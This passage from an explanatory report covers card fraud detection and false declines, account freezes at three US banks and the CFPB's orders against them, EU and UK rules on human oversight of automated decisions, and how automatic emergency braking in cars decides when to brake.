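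The difference from Europe is especially large for in-person payments. In a 2026 briefing for the Kansas City Fed, the economist Fumiko Hayashi calculated that in-person fraud on the dual-message networks was 0.142% of spending, about 20 times the EEA rate. More recent American evidence comes from a late-2025 survey in Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report*. More than 400 risk professionals at financial institutions reported rising fraud, with cheques and debit cards hit hardest.

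### Why most flagged payments can be honest

Suppose a model flags 90% of fraudulent payments and only 0.1% of honest ones. At the EEA's fraud rate, about 1,536 of every 10 million payments are fraudulent. The model would flag about 1,380 of those and about 10,000 honest payments, or roughly seven honest payments for every fraudulent one.

With a base rate *b*, a share *t* of frauds that the model flags and a share *f* of honest payments that it flags, the probability that a flagged payment is fraudulent is

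*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In this example it is 12%. To flag no more honest payments than fraudulent ones, the model could make a mistake on only one honest payment in about 7,200. The result depends heavily on the base rate, as the same model shows when applied to different kinds of payment:

| Payments | Base rate | Frauds flagged per 10 million payments | Honest payments flagged | Honest payments per fraud |
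|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person, EEA, 2024 | 0.003% | 270 | 10,000 | 37 |
| All cards, EEA, 2024 | 0.015% | 1,383 | 9,998 | 7.2 |
| Remote, EEA, 2024 | 0.068% | 6,120 | 9,993 | 1.6 |
| US debit, dual-message networks, 2023 | 0.12% | 10,800 | 9,988 | 0.9 |

These base rates are somewhat too low for this purpose because they count only fraud that got past existing defences, and a model also has to handle failed attempts. Banks in Britain prevented £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025, so thieves tried to take about 3.2 times as much as they got. If the same ratio of attempted to successful fraud applied to the number of payments in the EEA, the model would still flag about 2.2 honest payments for every fraudulent one.

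A bank may have good reason to accept such a ratio, because a 12% probability of fraud is well above the 3.6% threshold in the earlier example. However, that example assumed a loss of £400, and the average fraudulent card payment in the EEA is only €76.

### How many honest payments are declined

The official statistics above count fraud but not honest payments that were refused, often called false declines. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) gives the example of a fictional customer who spends a bonus on an electric car. Her bank refuses the payment because the purchase is unusual for her, and she pays another way. False declines are hard to count. Stripe points out that a business doesn't always know why a customer abandoned a purchase, and nobody can see whether the cardholder would have disputed a payment that was refused.

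One of the few figures with a stated method comes from Javelin Strategy & Research's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, which found that 6.7% of American consumers, or one in 15, had experienced a fraud-related false positive in 2017. The firm used a random-sample panel of consumers and measured the share of people affected, which is much higher than the share of payments affected because each person makes many payments.

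Many of the other figures come from companies that sell fraud prevention. Davie (2020), in *False Dichotomy*, states that one in six cardholders has experienced a false decline, but does not say how this was measured. Davie was an executive at Fiserv, which sells payment technology to banks. The article also cites a forecast by the research firm Aite Group that losses from false declines would reach $443 billion by 2021. Its most informative evidence is Fiserv's own study of 20 million American debit cardholders, in which 20% of those with more than one false decline in six months stopped using the card. The sample is large, but some of these people might have stopped even without the declines.

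The share of online payments that fail can be mistaken for the share that are falsely declined. A study by the news and research company PYMNTS and the payments firm Nuvei surveyed 300 executives at large online retailers and found that 11% of American firms' online payments fail, according to PYMNTS's *43% of Retailers Say False Declines Are a Major Problem for Shoppers*. Yet Finextra's *Are false declines costing you more than actual fraud?*, a post on a financial news site, cites a Worldpay blog for the claim that 11% of American online transactions are "falsely declined". Some payments fail for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as an empty account, and some suspicions of fraud are correct. Visa's *Helping to maximize merchant success through authorization and fraud prevention* (2025) ranks suspected fraud as the second most common reason for declines worldwide.

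Chargebacks911, a company that helps merchants with disputed payments, claims that fraud filters can block 75 times more legitimate revenue than fraud, according to Financial IT's *False Declines Are Quietly Costing Merchants More Than Fraud Itself, Warns Chargebacks911* (2025). If that were typical of British cards, the £1.33 billion of prevented fraud would imply about £100 billion of wrongly refused purchases. That would be nearly a tenth of total card spending, which UK Finance's figures imply is roughly £1 trillion, so the ratio is hard to believe as an average.

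Ant's operating limits are a more useful guide. Its system intervenes in the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores, so at that stage it can wrongly stop at most about one honest payment in 200. Ant is only one company, and a bank or network may refuse further payments, but this limit is far below 11%. The trend is also uncertain. Visa Acceptance Solutions, a Visa business that serves merchants, reports from a 2026 industry survey that false positives are still rising while fraud is falling.

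### Models trained on payment histories

In 2025 and 2026, several payment companies introduced large models that learn from sequences of payments. Conventional models depend mainly on features people designed, such as the average purchase amount. The new models can also find patterns in the payments themselves, using methods related to those used in chatbots.

Visa's TREASURE, for example, is a model that Yeh and colleagues trained on each card's payments in order, to predict the next one, including its amount and merchant. This step needs no fraud labels, because the prediction is checked against the actual next payment. The model also predicts how the network will respond to the current payment, such as by approving or declining it. Visa has more than 150 million merchants, far too many to compare at every step, so the training compares the correct merchant with a random sample of others.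 Predicting a cardholder's normal behaviour gives the model a basis for recognizing abnormal behaviour, and Yeh and colleagues report that TREASURE was 111% better at this than Visa's production systems. This does not mean that it caught twice as much fraud, because abnormal behaviour is not always fraud.

These models need a lot of data. According to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow, Visa trained TREASURE on six billion card transactions, and a consumer banking model called PRAGMA was trained on 24 billion events involving 26 million users. Mastercard is training its own model on billions of anonymized transactions and plans to use hundreds of billions. Stripe trained its Payments Foundation Model on tens of billions of transactions and says its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses rose by 64%. In these attacks, thieves try many stolen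 card numbers to find out which ones work. In 2026, Stripe also introduced custom models that use a business's own data, such as customers' loyalty status. It reports that they detect at least 15% more fraud for early users with no increase in false positives.

Ant tested its model on live payments from June 8 to August 2, 2026. The model has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and combines payment histories with conventional features and connections between users. Han and colleagues randomly divided payments between this model, a conventional one based on decision trees and an earlier neural network. All three scored their payments without intervening. The conventional model's top 0.5% of scores included 7.4% of the payments later confirmed as risky, compared with 16.5% for the earlier neural network and 29.8% for the new model.

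In the second stage, from August 3 to October 14, each model made real decisions under the same 0.5% limit. The value of chargebacks, which are payments a bank takes back from the merchant after a dispute, was 28% lower with the new model than with the conventional one, or 26% lower after adjusting for payment dates. The paper's headline figure, a 37.9% reduction in losses, covers all the payment businesses in the trial. The second-stage card results are better evidence about card fraud because they come from the period when the models were making the decisions.

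The live results were much lower than those on IBM's synthetic card payments, where the new model caught 83% of fraud within the same 0.5% limit. High catch rates on synthetic data may therefore not predict performance on real payments well, and the 90% in the base-rate example is high for a live system.

A 0.5% limit allows 50,000 interventions in 10 million payments. If Ant's payments had the EEA's fraud rate for remote purchases, 6,800 would be fraudulent, so even a model that caught every fraud would intervene in 43,200 legitimate payments if it used the whole limit. With the catch rates from the live test, the conventional model would intervene in about 98 legitimate payments for every fraud it caught, and the new model in about 24.

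## How a blocked cardholder gets the card back

If most of the payments that a fraud system stops are legitimate, the harm it does depends largely on how quickly and completely cardholders can undo its mistakes. One text message restored the card of the Halifax customer in Dubai. Other people have waited weeks for their money, and some faced eviction in the meantime.

### From the alert to the second attempt

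Most cardholders need only the first four steps below. The last two are for those whose reply doesn't settle the matter.

| Step | Who can undo the block | How long it takes | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Bank staff, though none may have seen the case | Seconds | The phone is off, or the bank has an old number |
| Reply | The cardholder, if the bank accepts replies automatically | Until the cardholder sees the message | The cardholder doesn't recognize the purchase |
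| Lifting the block | The bank's software, acting on the reply | Minutes | The software soon blocks the card again |
| Second attempt | Nobody needs to, but the shop must take the payment again | A minute or so | The item has sold out, or the bank declines the new payment |
| Call centre | An agent, if the bank has given agents the authority | Minutes to hours | Long queues, failed identity checks |
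| Investigator | The investigator | Hours to weeks | The case waits unread |

The cardholder's reply can override the block only because the bank has set its software to act on it. FICO sells fraud software to banks. In its alert system, a cardholder who confirms the purchase settles the case without speaking to anyone. If the cardholder reports fraud instead, the system connects the call to the bank's fraud call centre.

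Either reply to a fraud alert can be wrong. A customer may report a genuine purchase as fraud because the alert names a parent company they have never heard of, and then have to wait for a replacement card. A thief may also confirm a fraudulent purchase, as with online identity checks.

Once the block is lifted, the customer has to try the purchase again, and the bank's software scores the new request like any other. Several failed attempts in a row can look like someone testing a stolen card, so retrying while the card is blocked may make another decline more likely.

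### Why investigators fall behind

FICO reports, in undated figures, that one client sent more than 950,000 suspicious cases through the system in a single November, and that about half were resolved automatically. FICO equates the automated half with the work of over 500 call-centre agents, which implies at most about 950 cases per agent a month, or roughly 45 per working day. The other half, about 475,000 cases, still needed a person or remained unresolved.

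The number of cases also varies from day to day. The same client submitted over 80,000 on Black Friday, about two and a half times its daily average for the month. A bank with only enough staff for an average day would have fallen far behind.

Most of this effort goes into clearing honest customers. If seven of every eight alerts are false, as in the earlier example, an agent who checks 45 alerts a day finds five or six frauds. If 24 honest payments are flagged for every fraud, the agent finds fewer than two. The Fraud Detection Handbook warns that investigators may start to ignore alerts if too many are false, so it makes precise alerts the main goal of a fraud model.

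When a tired investigator ignores an alert, the effect depends on whether the bank has already blocked the card. If the bank was waiting for the investigator's decision, a thief can keep spending, and the missed fraud is a false negative. If the bank blocked the card first, an honest customer may be left without it, which prolongs a false positive.

Even a small shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose a bank blocks 1,000 cards a day that need a manual check, and its staff can check 900. After 20 days, 2,000 customers are waiting, and the next one will wait more than two days. Text alerts help because the cardholder usually knows whether the payment was genuine. They also leave investigators more time for customers who can't answer by text.

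### What lifting the block doesn't restore

When the bank lifts a block, the cardholder regains access to the card and the money, but this doesn't reverse losses the block has already caused, such as a flight missed because the airline couldn't take payment, or a shop's lost sale when the customer bought the item elsewhere. Other losses grow the longer the block lasts. A tenant whose account is unavailable for an hour can still pay the rent that day, but after three weeks the landlord may have charged a late fee or begun an eviction.

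The harm to the customer grows with how much the bank blocks, as well as how long the block lasts. A customer with a second card may barely notice a blocked card. An account freeze cuts off access to the whole account, including money for rent and bills, and sometimes stops new deposits too.

A freeze may also stop more fraud, because a thief might have other ways into the account. It is useful to compare each action with the next milder one. In the hypothetical example below, the block still costs £400 if the payment is fraudulent and £15 if it is honest.

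| Action | Loss prevented if the payment is fraudulent | Cost if it is honest | Probability of fraud above which it beats the milder choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the payment | £150 | £5 | 3.2% |
| Block the card for a few minutes | £400 | £15 | 3.8% |
| Freeze the account for two weeks | £500 | £400 | 79% |

The freeze prevents only £100 more fraud than the block but costs an honest customer £385 more, so it is the better choice only when the probability of fraud is above 385/485, or 79%. If the bank compared the freeze with doing nothing, the threshold would be 44%, and the bank would freeze many accounts when a block would have been better.

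### Three banks that froze accounts

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has penalized three large banks over such freezes. All three accepted its orders without admitting or denying the findings.

The earliest freezes, described in CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo, concerned suspicious deposits rather than card purchases. From at least 2011 to October 2016, an automated system flagged suspect accounts and employees reviewed them before the bank acted, unlike in an ordinary card block. But when the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts.

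Customers went without their money for at least two weeks on average. The freeze ended when Wells Fargo closed the account and returned the balance. The bank agreed to pay over $160 million to more than one million customers, or roughly $160 each. The CFPB also ordered it to use a milder restraint, such as holding only the suspicious deposit, whenever that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. This requirement is similar to the comparison in the table, but it uses a legal standard instead of prices.

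Bank of America's freezes affected people who had themselves reported fraud. Twelve American states paid unemployment benefits on prepaid cards issued by the bank, and reports of unauthorized payments surged during the pandemic. Many were genuine, but CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* acknowledges that a significant number of criminals were also claiming benefits and filing false reports.

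Until September 2020, the bank's investigators could compare a disputed payment with the cardholder's habits, look at cash machine footage or contact the cardholder. According to CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank, an automated filter then replaced these steps for many reports. If a report matched any of three indicators, the bank rejected it and froze the account. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose both the claim and access to the money left in the account. In an internal presentation in September 2020, the bank had conceded that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which was "unmanageable" given the volume.

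The filter wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports from over 100,000 people. Those with frozen accounts waited weeks, and sometimes months, for their benefits. Some missed phone and utility payments, and some faced foreclosure, eviction or car repossession.

Appealing a freeze was hard, especially in California, where the bank's rejection letters didn't mention the freeze and some call-centre agents wrongly told customers that the state had ordered it. Until March 2021, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department, which had not known about the filter in advance. The only exceptions were people whose complaints reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff and received an average of 6.7 million calls a week. In August it was answering and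 resolving 1% of its calls.

The bank also treated the freezes as more urgent than they were. Because of a fault, accounts that the filter flagged between October 4 and December 2, 2020 stayed open. After noticing the fault, the bank froze them on about December 17, except where the customer had a pending or successful appeal. It froze some accounts ten weeks after the filter had flagged them, which was ample time for a thief to spend the money and for the bank to ask the cardholder for proof of identity.

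In March 2021, Bank of America switched from freezes to blocks. A block still stopped every transaction, but cardholders could now prove their identity to the bank itself, which then released the card. The CFPB later prohibited the bank from freezing these accounts or rejecting reports solely on the result of an automated filter. Under the order, a person had to take part in the decision to freeze an account, rather than just being able to override it afterward.

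U.S. Bank offered its customers a way to appeal, but the process worked badly. In the summer of 2020, the bank adopted broader criteria for freezing unemployment benefit cards and froze the accounts of tens of thousands of people who were entitled to the money. CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) describes how call-centre agents told customers to fax a government ID, a Social Security card and a tax document. The bank rejected some of the faxes as blurry or illegible, often without explaining clearly how to fix them, so customers had to send them several times.

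An app for sending photographs became available in late September 2020, but agents kept telling some customers to use the fax until at least mid-November. In data from that December, half of the app submissions failed. Eligible customers needed a month or longer on average to regain access after freezes that began between August and November, and still needed several weeks after later freezes.

Banking Dive reported that the bank defended the freezes as an anti-fraud measure that followed a 40-fold increase in the benefits it had to distribute. In its findings on the freezes, the CFPB said the bank acted unfairly by failing to give eligible people an adequate and timely way to verify their identity. It didn't condemn the broader criteria for freezing accounts. A bank can therefore break the law by failing to provide a working override, even if it had good reason to act first.

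| | Wells Fargo | Bank of America | U.S. Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | Over 1 million | Over 100,000 | Tens of thousands |
| Length of freezes | At least two weeks on average | Weeks, sometimes months | A month or longer on average, later several weeks |
| CFPB penalty | $1.7 billion, mostly not comparable | $100 million | $15 million |
| CFPB order | Ended by January 2025 | Due to run until July 2027 | Ended September 2025 |

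The Wells Fargo penalty also covers misconduct involving car loans, mortgages and fees. In its summary of that case, CFPB (2022) criticized the bank for freezing accounts "when lesser restraints were available". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, separately fined Bank of America $125 million and U.S. Bank $15 million. CFPB expected Bank of America to compensate customers with hundreds of millions of dollars, while U.S. Bank's compensation came to $5.7 million.

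Two of the three CFPB orders are no longer in force. The CFPB terminated its 2022 order against Wells Fargo (PYMNTS, *CFPB Terminates 2022 Consent Order Against Wells Fargo*). It ended its order against U.S. Bank more than three years early and waived any alleged failure to comply with it (CFPB, *U.S. Bank National Association*). The third order, against Bank of America, has a five-year term and is due to expire in July 2027, unless the CFPB ends it sooner or takes action over a violation. The OCC closed its own Bank of America order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*).

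American law is more precise about disputed payments than about freezes. A bank normally has ten business days to investigate a payment that a customer reports as unauthorized. It can take 45 days, or 90 in some cases, if it provisionally refunds the money. For freezes, the CFPB relied on the general ban on unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Freezing someone's unemployment benefits for a month clearly meets this test, but the test gives little guidance on whether a bank may take three hours or three days to lift a block.

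### What European law requires

Article 68 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which member states have written into national law, lets a bank reserve in its contract the right to block a card for objectively justified reasons. These are suspected fraud, the security of the card and, for cards with a credit line, a significantly increased risk that the customer can't repay.

Under the directive, the bank must tell the customer about the block and the reasons for it, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards. It must unblock or replace the card once those reasons no longer exist.

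The duty to unblock is limited because Article 68 sets no deadline and the bank itself first judges whether its reasons for the block still exist. The bank can also withhold its explanation for the block if giving it would compromise security or break another law, such as a ban on alerting suspected money launderers. When a bank declines a payment, Article 79 requires it to notify the customer and, where possible, to give the reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind the refusal.

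The EU plans to replace these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. The European Commission's original proposal gave companies 18 months to comply after it enters into force. On that timetable, Article 68 would still govern card blocks at the end of 2026.

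Data protection law adds a right to reach a person, but only for serious decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorizes them or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 probably doesn't cover a two-minute block during a grocery trip, but the effect is almost certainly significant enough if a block keeps someone from their wages for a month.

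Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which a law may authorize automated decisions. Recitals aren't binding on their own, so a bank relying on this exception needs a law that authorizes the decision and includes suitable safeguards. Those safeguards don't have to be the same three rights, so a cardholder's right to a human review can depend on which exception the bank uses.

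Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Previously, a company needed a specific justification to make a significant decision without human involvement. The new rules generally permit such decisions and rely on people being able to get them overridden, with tighter limits when a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. Companies must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, so the rules still cover a card freeze that an employee approves without reading the case.

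The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements for human oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarizes Article 14, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also remain alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III.

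The postponement makes no difference to card fraud models. Annex III lists AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but that entry expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Article 14 can therefore apply to a model that refuses someone a loan but not to one that blocks their card. Article 14 requires that people be able to override decisions, not that they approve each one in advance, so a bank that already lets customers reverse blocks quickly could meet much of it without slowing down. This weakens one argument for the exclusion, that fraud detection has to be fast.

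### Whether the override works in practice

A right to human intervention is of little use if the person who intervenes can't change anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs a way to override the system, the information to judge its decision, the agency to depart from it, and intentions that fit the role. The Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also advises organizations to give reviewers enough time.

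One of its examples is a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much help they would get. Job-centre advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes.

The Supervisor concentrates on people who can step in before a decision takes effect, whereas a call-centre agent deals with a block that is already in place. The same conditions still help to locate what went wrong at the American banks:

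- **Mechanism.** U.S. Bank had an app for proving identity, but half the submissions failed.
- **Information.** Bank of America's letters in California told customers that it had rejected their claims but not that it had frozen their accounts.
- **Authority.** An agent who had to refer callers to a state department couldn't lift the freeze, however convincing the caller was.
- **Time.** The state department had far too few staff for the number of people calling.

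It is harder for outsiders to check whether the staff who review blocks have intentions that fit their role. The Supervisor cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but their performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued. A bank that judged its fraud staff only by the losses they prevented would create a similar incentive, because staff could be marked down for lifting a block but not for keeping an honest customer waiting.

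Inattentive reviewers caused almost none of these failures. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) separates failures of the human component, such as fatigue and automation bias, from failures of the process, such as giving the reviewer too little power, too little time to react or late notification. The American cases were mostly process failures, so better training for call-centre agents would have achieved little unless the banks had also let them release the money.

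Chiodo and colleagues also distinguish people who can only stop a machine from those whose answers shape what it does next. A cardholder who can reply only yes or no to an alert has limited influence on what the system does next. The reply settles one purchase, but the cardholder can't add that they will be abroad for two more weeks. U.S. Bank's customers had the same problem on a larger scale. Until January 2021, the bank kept freezing the accounts of some people who had already proved their identity and regained access, and they had to start again.

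## How a car decides to brake by itself

A car about to hit the vehicle in front has a second or two to detect it, predict the crash, warn the driver and stop, whereas a bank that blocks the wrong card can correct the mistake later. At higher speeds, the car has to start braking earlier, when a crash is less certain.

### Detecting and tracking an obstacle

Most systems use a camera behind the windscreen, a radar unit at the front of the car, or both. The camera is better for identifying objects, such as a pedestrian or the back of a van, but the software often has to estimate their distance indirectly, for instance from how large they look. Radar measures distance from the time its radio waves take to echo back, and closing speed from the change in their frequency, but it shows an object's shape and height much less clearly.

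Radar and cameras fail in different ways. A steel plate over roadworks produces a strong radar echo even though a car can drive across it. A bridge also produces a strong echo, and a radar that measures height badly may place the bridge in the car's lane. A camera's software may mistake a dark shadow for an obstacle or miss a pedestrian at night.

Using both sensors removes many of these errors, because a shadow returns no radar echo. But the software needs a rule for cases where the sensors disagree. If the software ignores radar echoes from stationary objects unless the camera confirms them, the car will brake for fewer bridges, but it may hit a stopped lorry that the camera's software doesn't recognize.

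The software then tracks each object by matching its position from one measurement to the next. More measurements give a better estimate of the object's speed and direction, but they take time. In one American government test, a child-sized mannequin moves out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h and comes into view as little as 1.6 seconds before the test car would reach it.

### Predicting a crash

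The software also has to predict where the car and the object are going. On a bend, an oncoming car that is in its own lane can be straight ahead for a moment. If the software assumes both cars will keep going straight, it will predict a head-on crash. Cars parked on the outside of a bend cause the same problem.

When a person is driving, the software has to estimate the car's path from the steering and speed. A self-driving vehicle has an advantage because its software has already planned the path. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes an independent emergency brake, with its own laser sensor, that monitors only the planned corridor, and only as far ahead as the vehicle needs to react and stop.

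If an object lies in the predicted path, the software estimates the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. A car doing 50 km/h that is 30 metres from a stopped van has 2.2 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, defines time to collision by assuming that both vehicles keep their current speeds, according to *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2021).

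The assumption that closing speed stays constant is wrong when the car in front is braking. Suppose two cars are travelling at 80 km/h, 12 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 0.5 g, or half the acceleration due to gravity. One second later, the gap is 9.5 metres and the closing speed is 4.9 m/s, so the calculated time to collision is 1.9 seconds. If the front car keeps braking and the other doesn't brake, they will collide in 1.2 seconds.

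Engineers therefore also use other measures, such as the deceleration the car would need to avoid the crash. For a stationary obstacle at distance *s*, this is *v*²/(2*s*), where *v* is the car's speed. At 50 km/h it is 4.8 m/s² from 20 metres away and 9 m/s² from 10.7 metres, which is close to the most that tyres can provide on a dry road. *Corridor-Based Monitoring* also cites a method that simulates many ways the scene could develop, to allow for uncertainty about what other road users will do. This method comes closest to estimating the probability *p* in the earlier cost comparison.

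A system that uses time to collision needs a threshold for acting. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites a study in which systems that intervened at a longer time to collision avoided more pedestrian crashes. According to the review, however, setting the time too long causes false positives. The threshold for blocking a bank card involves the same trade-off.

### Warning, partial braking and full braking

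The car usually starts by sounding a warning and showing a light on the dashboard. The warning has to come early enough for the driver to respond, so it is based on weaker evidence than any later stage, but a mistaken warning does less harm than mistaken braking. If the driver brakes too gently, the system adds braking force.

If the driver does nothing, the car may brake partially before it brakes fully. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) simulated four designs for protecting pedestrians and cyclists. All four first slowed the car at 4 m/s² when the time to collision was between 1.5 and 0.5 seconds, and used 9 m/s² for emergency braking.

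Half a second of partial braking slows a car from 50 km/h to about 43 km/h. This shortens its emergency stopping distance from 10.7 to 7.9 metres, which gives the software more time to check whether the danger is real. If there is no danger, the car can release the brakes after a mild slowdown.

Full braking can still fail to stop the car in time if the software overestimates the road's grip. A system that calculates stopping distance for dry tarmac will start braking too late on ice, even if it has identified the obstacle correctly.

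### The last moment to brake

A car travelling at speed *v* with a constant deceleration *a* stops in *v*/*a* seconds. Its average speed during that time is *v*/2, so it covers a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). To avoid a stationary obstacle, it must start braking at least that far away. It is still travelling at *v* at that point, so dividing the distance by *v* gives the latest time to collision at which braking alone can prevent the crash:

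*v* / (2*a*)

With a deceleration of 9 m/s², this is 0.77 seconds at 50 km/h, when the car is 10.7 metres from the obstacle. At 100 km/h it is 1.54 seconds and 42.9 metres. Doubling the speed doubles the time and quadruples the distance. For an obstacle moving ahead at a steady speed, *v* is the closing speed.

These figures assume that the brakes reach full force instantly. According to *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches*, at 120 km/h, an automatic system needs about 0.17 seconds to sense that it must brake, while a driver needs about 0.7 seconds to sense this and respond. A driver who is surprised or looking elsewhere can easily take 1.5 seconds.

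| Speed | Latest start for braking | Distance from obstacle | Latest moment for a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time to notice | Latest start for swerving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.77 s | 10.7 m | 2.27 s | 0.82 s |
| 80 km/h | 1.23 s | 27.4 m | 2.73 s | 0.82 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.54 s | 42.9 m | 3.04 s | 0.82 s |
| 130 km/h | 2.01 s | 72.4 m | 3.51 s | 0.82 s |

Suppose the driver notices the obstacle only at the last moment when automatic braking could still stop the car in time. At 50 km/h, the car hits the obstacle at full speed before the driver has touched the pedal. At 100 km/h, the driver starts braking 1.2 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 99 km/h. In the earlier formula, *d*, the share of harm that occurs while the system waits for a person, is therefore close to 1. Emergency braking meets the condition of time-critical harm more clearly than card blocking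 does, because a bank can often hold a payment.

### When a driver could still swerve

A driver can also avoid an obstacle by steering around it. A car swerving hard, with a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s², moves ½ × 6 × *t*² metres sideways in *t* seconds. To move 2 metres, roughly the width of a car, it needs √(4/6), or about 0.82 seconds. The calculation doesn't involve the car's forward speed, so the result is the same at 50 km/h and 130 km/h.

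Below about 53 km/h, the car can wait until it is too late for the driver to swerve, and still stop in time. Above that speed, to stop in time, it must start braking while the driver could still swerve. At 100 km/h, it must brake 1.54 seconds before impact, which is 0.73 seconds before the driver's last chance to swerve.

The driver may well be planning to steer around the vehicle ahead. Someone overtaking on a fast road often closes in on a slower vehicle before pulling out. With 1.54 seconds left before a collision, moving 2 metres sideways requires an acceleration of only 1.7 m/s², much gentler than an emergency swerve. Sensors on the front of the car can't distinguish this driver from one who is reading a text message and will not steer at all.

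Other road users are also harder to predict further ahead. If the vehicle in front starts to turn off, accelerating sideways at 2 m/s², it moves only 0.6 metres sideways in 0.77 seconds but 2.4 metres in 1.54 seconds, which may be enough to clear the lane. A car that has to brake 1.54 seconds before the predicted impact will therefore sometimes brake for a vehicle that would have moved out of its way in time.

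The calculation somewhat underestimates the time needed to swerve, because it leaves out turning the wheel and straightening up afterwards. It also assumes that the next lane is empty. However, if a wet road halves the grip, the time needed for braking doubles while the time needed for swerving rises by only 41%, so the two are equal at about 37 km/h instead of 53 km/h.

Designers have tried to resolve this conflict in different ways. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* describes four designs for preventing crashes with cyclists. The first braked based on the time to collision alone. The second also waited until the car could no longer steer clear, and the third until neither the car nor the cyclist could avoid the crash. The fourth could steer by itself when braking was no longer enough. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with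 a Leading Vehicle* (2023) sets a stricter test by calculating whether the driver could still brake or steer away comfortably.

Waiting reduces unnecessary braking, but at high speed the car then brakes too late to avoid the crash. A car that brakes from 100 km/h only when a swerve has become impossible hits a stationary obstacle at about 69 km/h, which is much better than 100 km/h but could still kill someone.

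By the earlier comparison, a car should brake on weaker evidence at higher speeds only if the harm of a crash, *L*, rises by a larger proportion than *C*, the harm of braking unnecessarily. A crash at 100 km/h involves four times the energy of one at 50 km/h, which raises *L*, but *C* rises too because unnecessary hard braking is more dangerous on a fast road.

### What the American standard requires

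Regulators have to decide how much of this risk of unnecessary braking to accept. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) did so in May 2024 with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which covers new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. The final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), reports nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving such vehicles in 2019, with 1,798 deaths. NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 362 lives and cost $354 million a year.

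The standard requires a system that warns the driver and brakes automatically when a crash is imminent. It must work at speeds of up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for vehicles ahead and 45 mph (73 km/h) for pedestrians. The car must also pass track tests without touching the target, at speeds given in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of the regulation:

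| Target | Speed of the car under test | Does anyone press the brake pedal? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80 km/h | No |
| Stopped car | 70–100 km/h | Yes |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | No |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 70–100 km/h | Yes |
| Car 12–40 metres ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | Tested both ways |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | No |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | No |
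| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | No |
| Pedestrian walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | No |

The standard requires a car to avoid the vehicle ahead entirely by itself at speeds up to 50 mph (80 km/h). Summaries often give the limit as 62 mph (100 km/h), but in tests at that speed a device presses the brake pedal about a second after the warning. It presses just hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g without help from the system, which must supply any further braking needed.

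NHTSA runs no track tests at 90 mph, and the standard doesn't define when a crash is "imminent". When carmakers asked for a definition, NHTSA (2024) let manufacturers decide when the car warns and brakes, provided their judgement is not clearly erroneous. However, the no-contact tests push manufacturers towards early braking.

Two further tests check for false positives. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, of the kind that covers holes in the road. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 metres apart. The system can brake gently and still pass, but it fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver. Partial braking at 4 m/s², about 0.4 g, would therefore fail.

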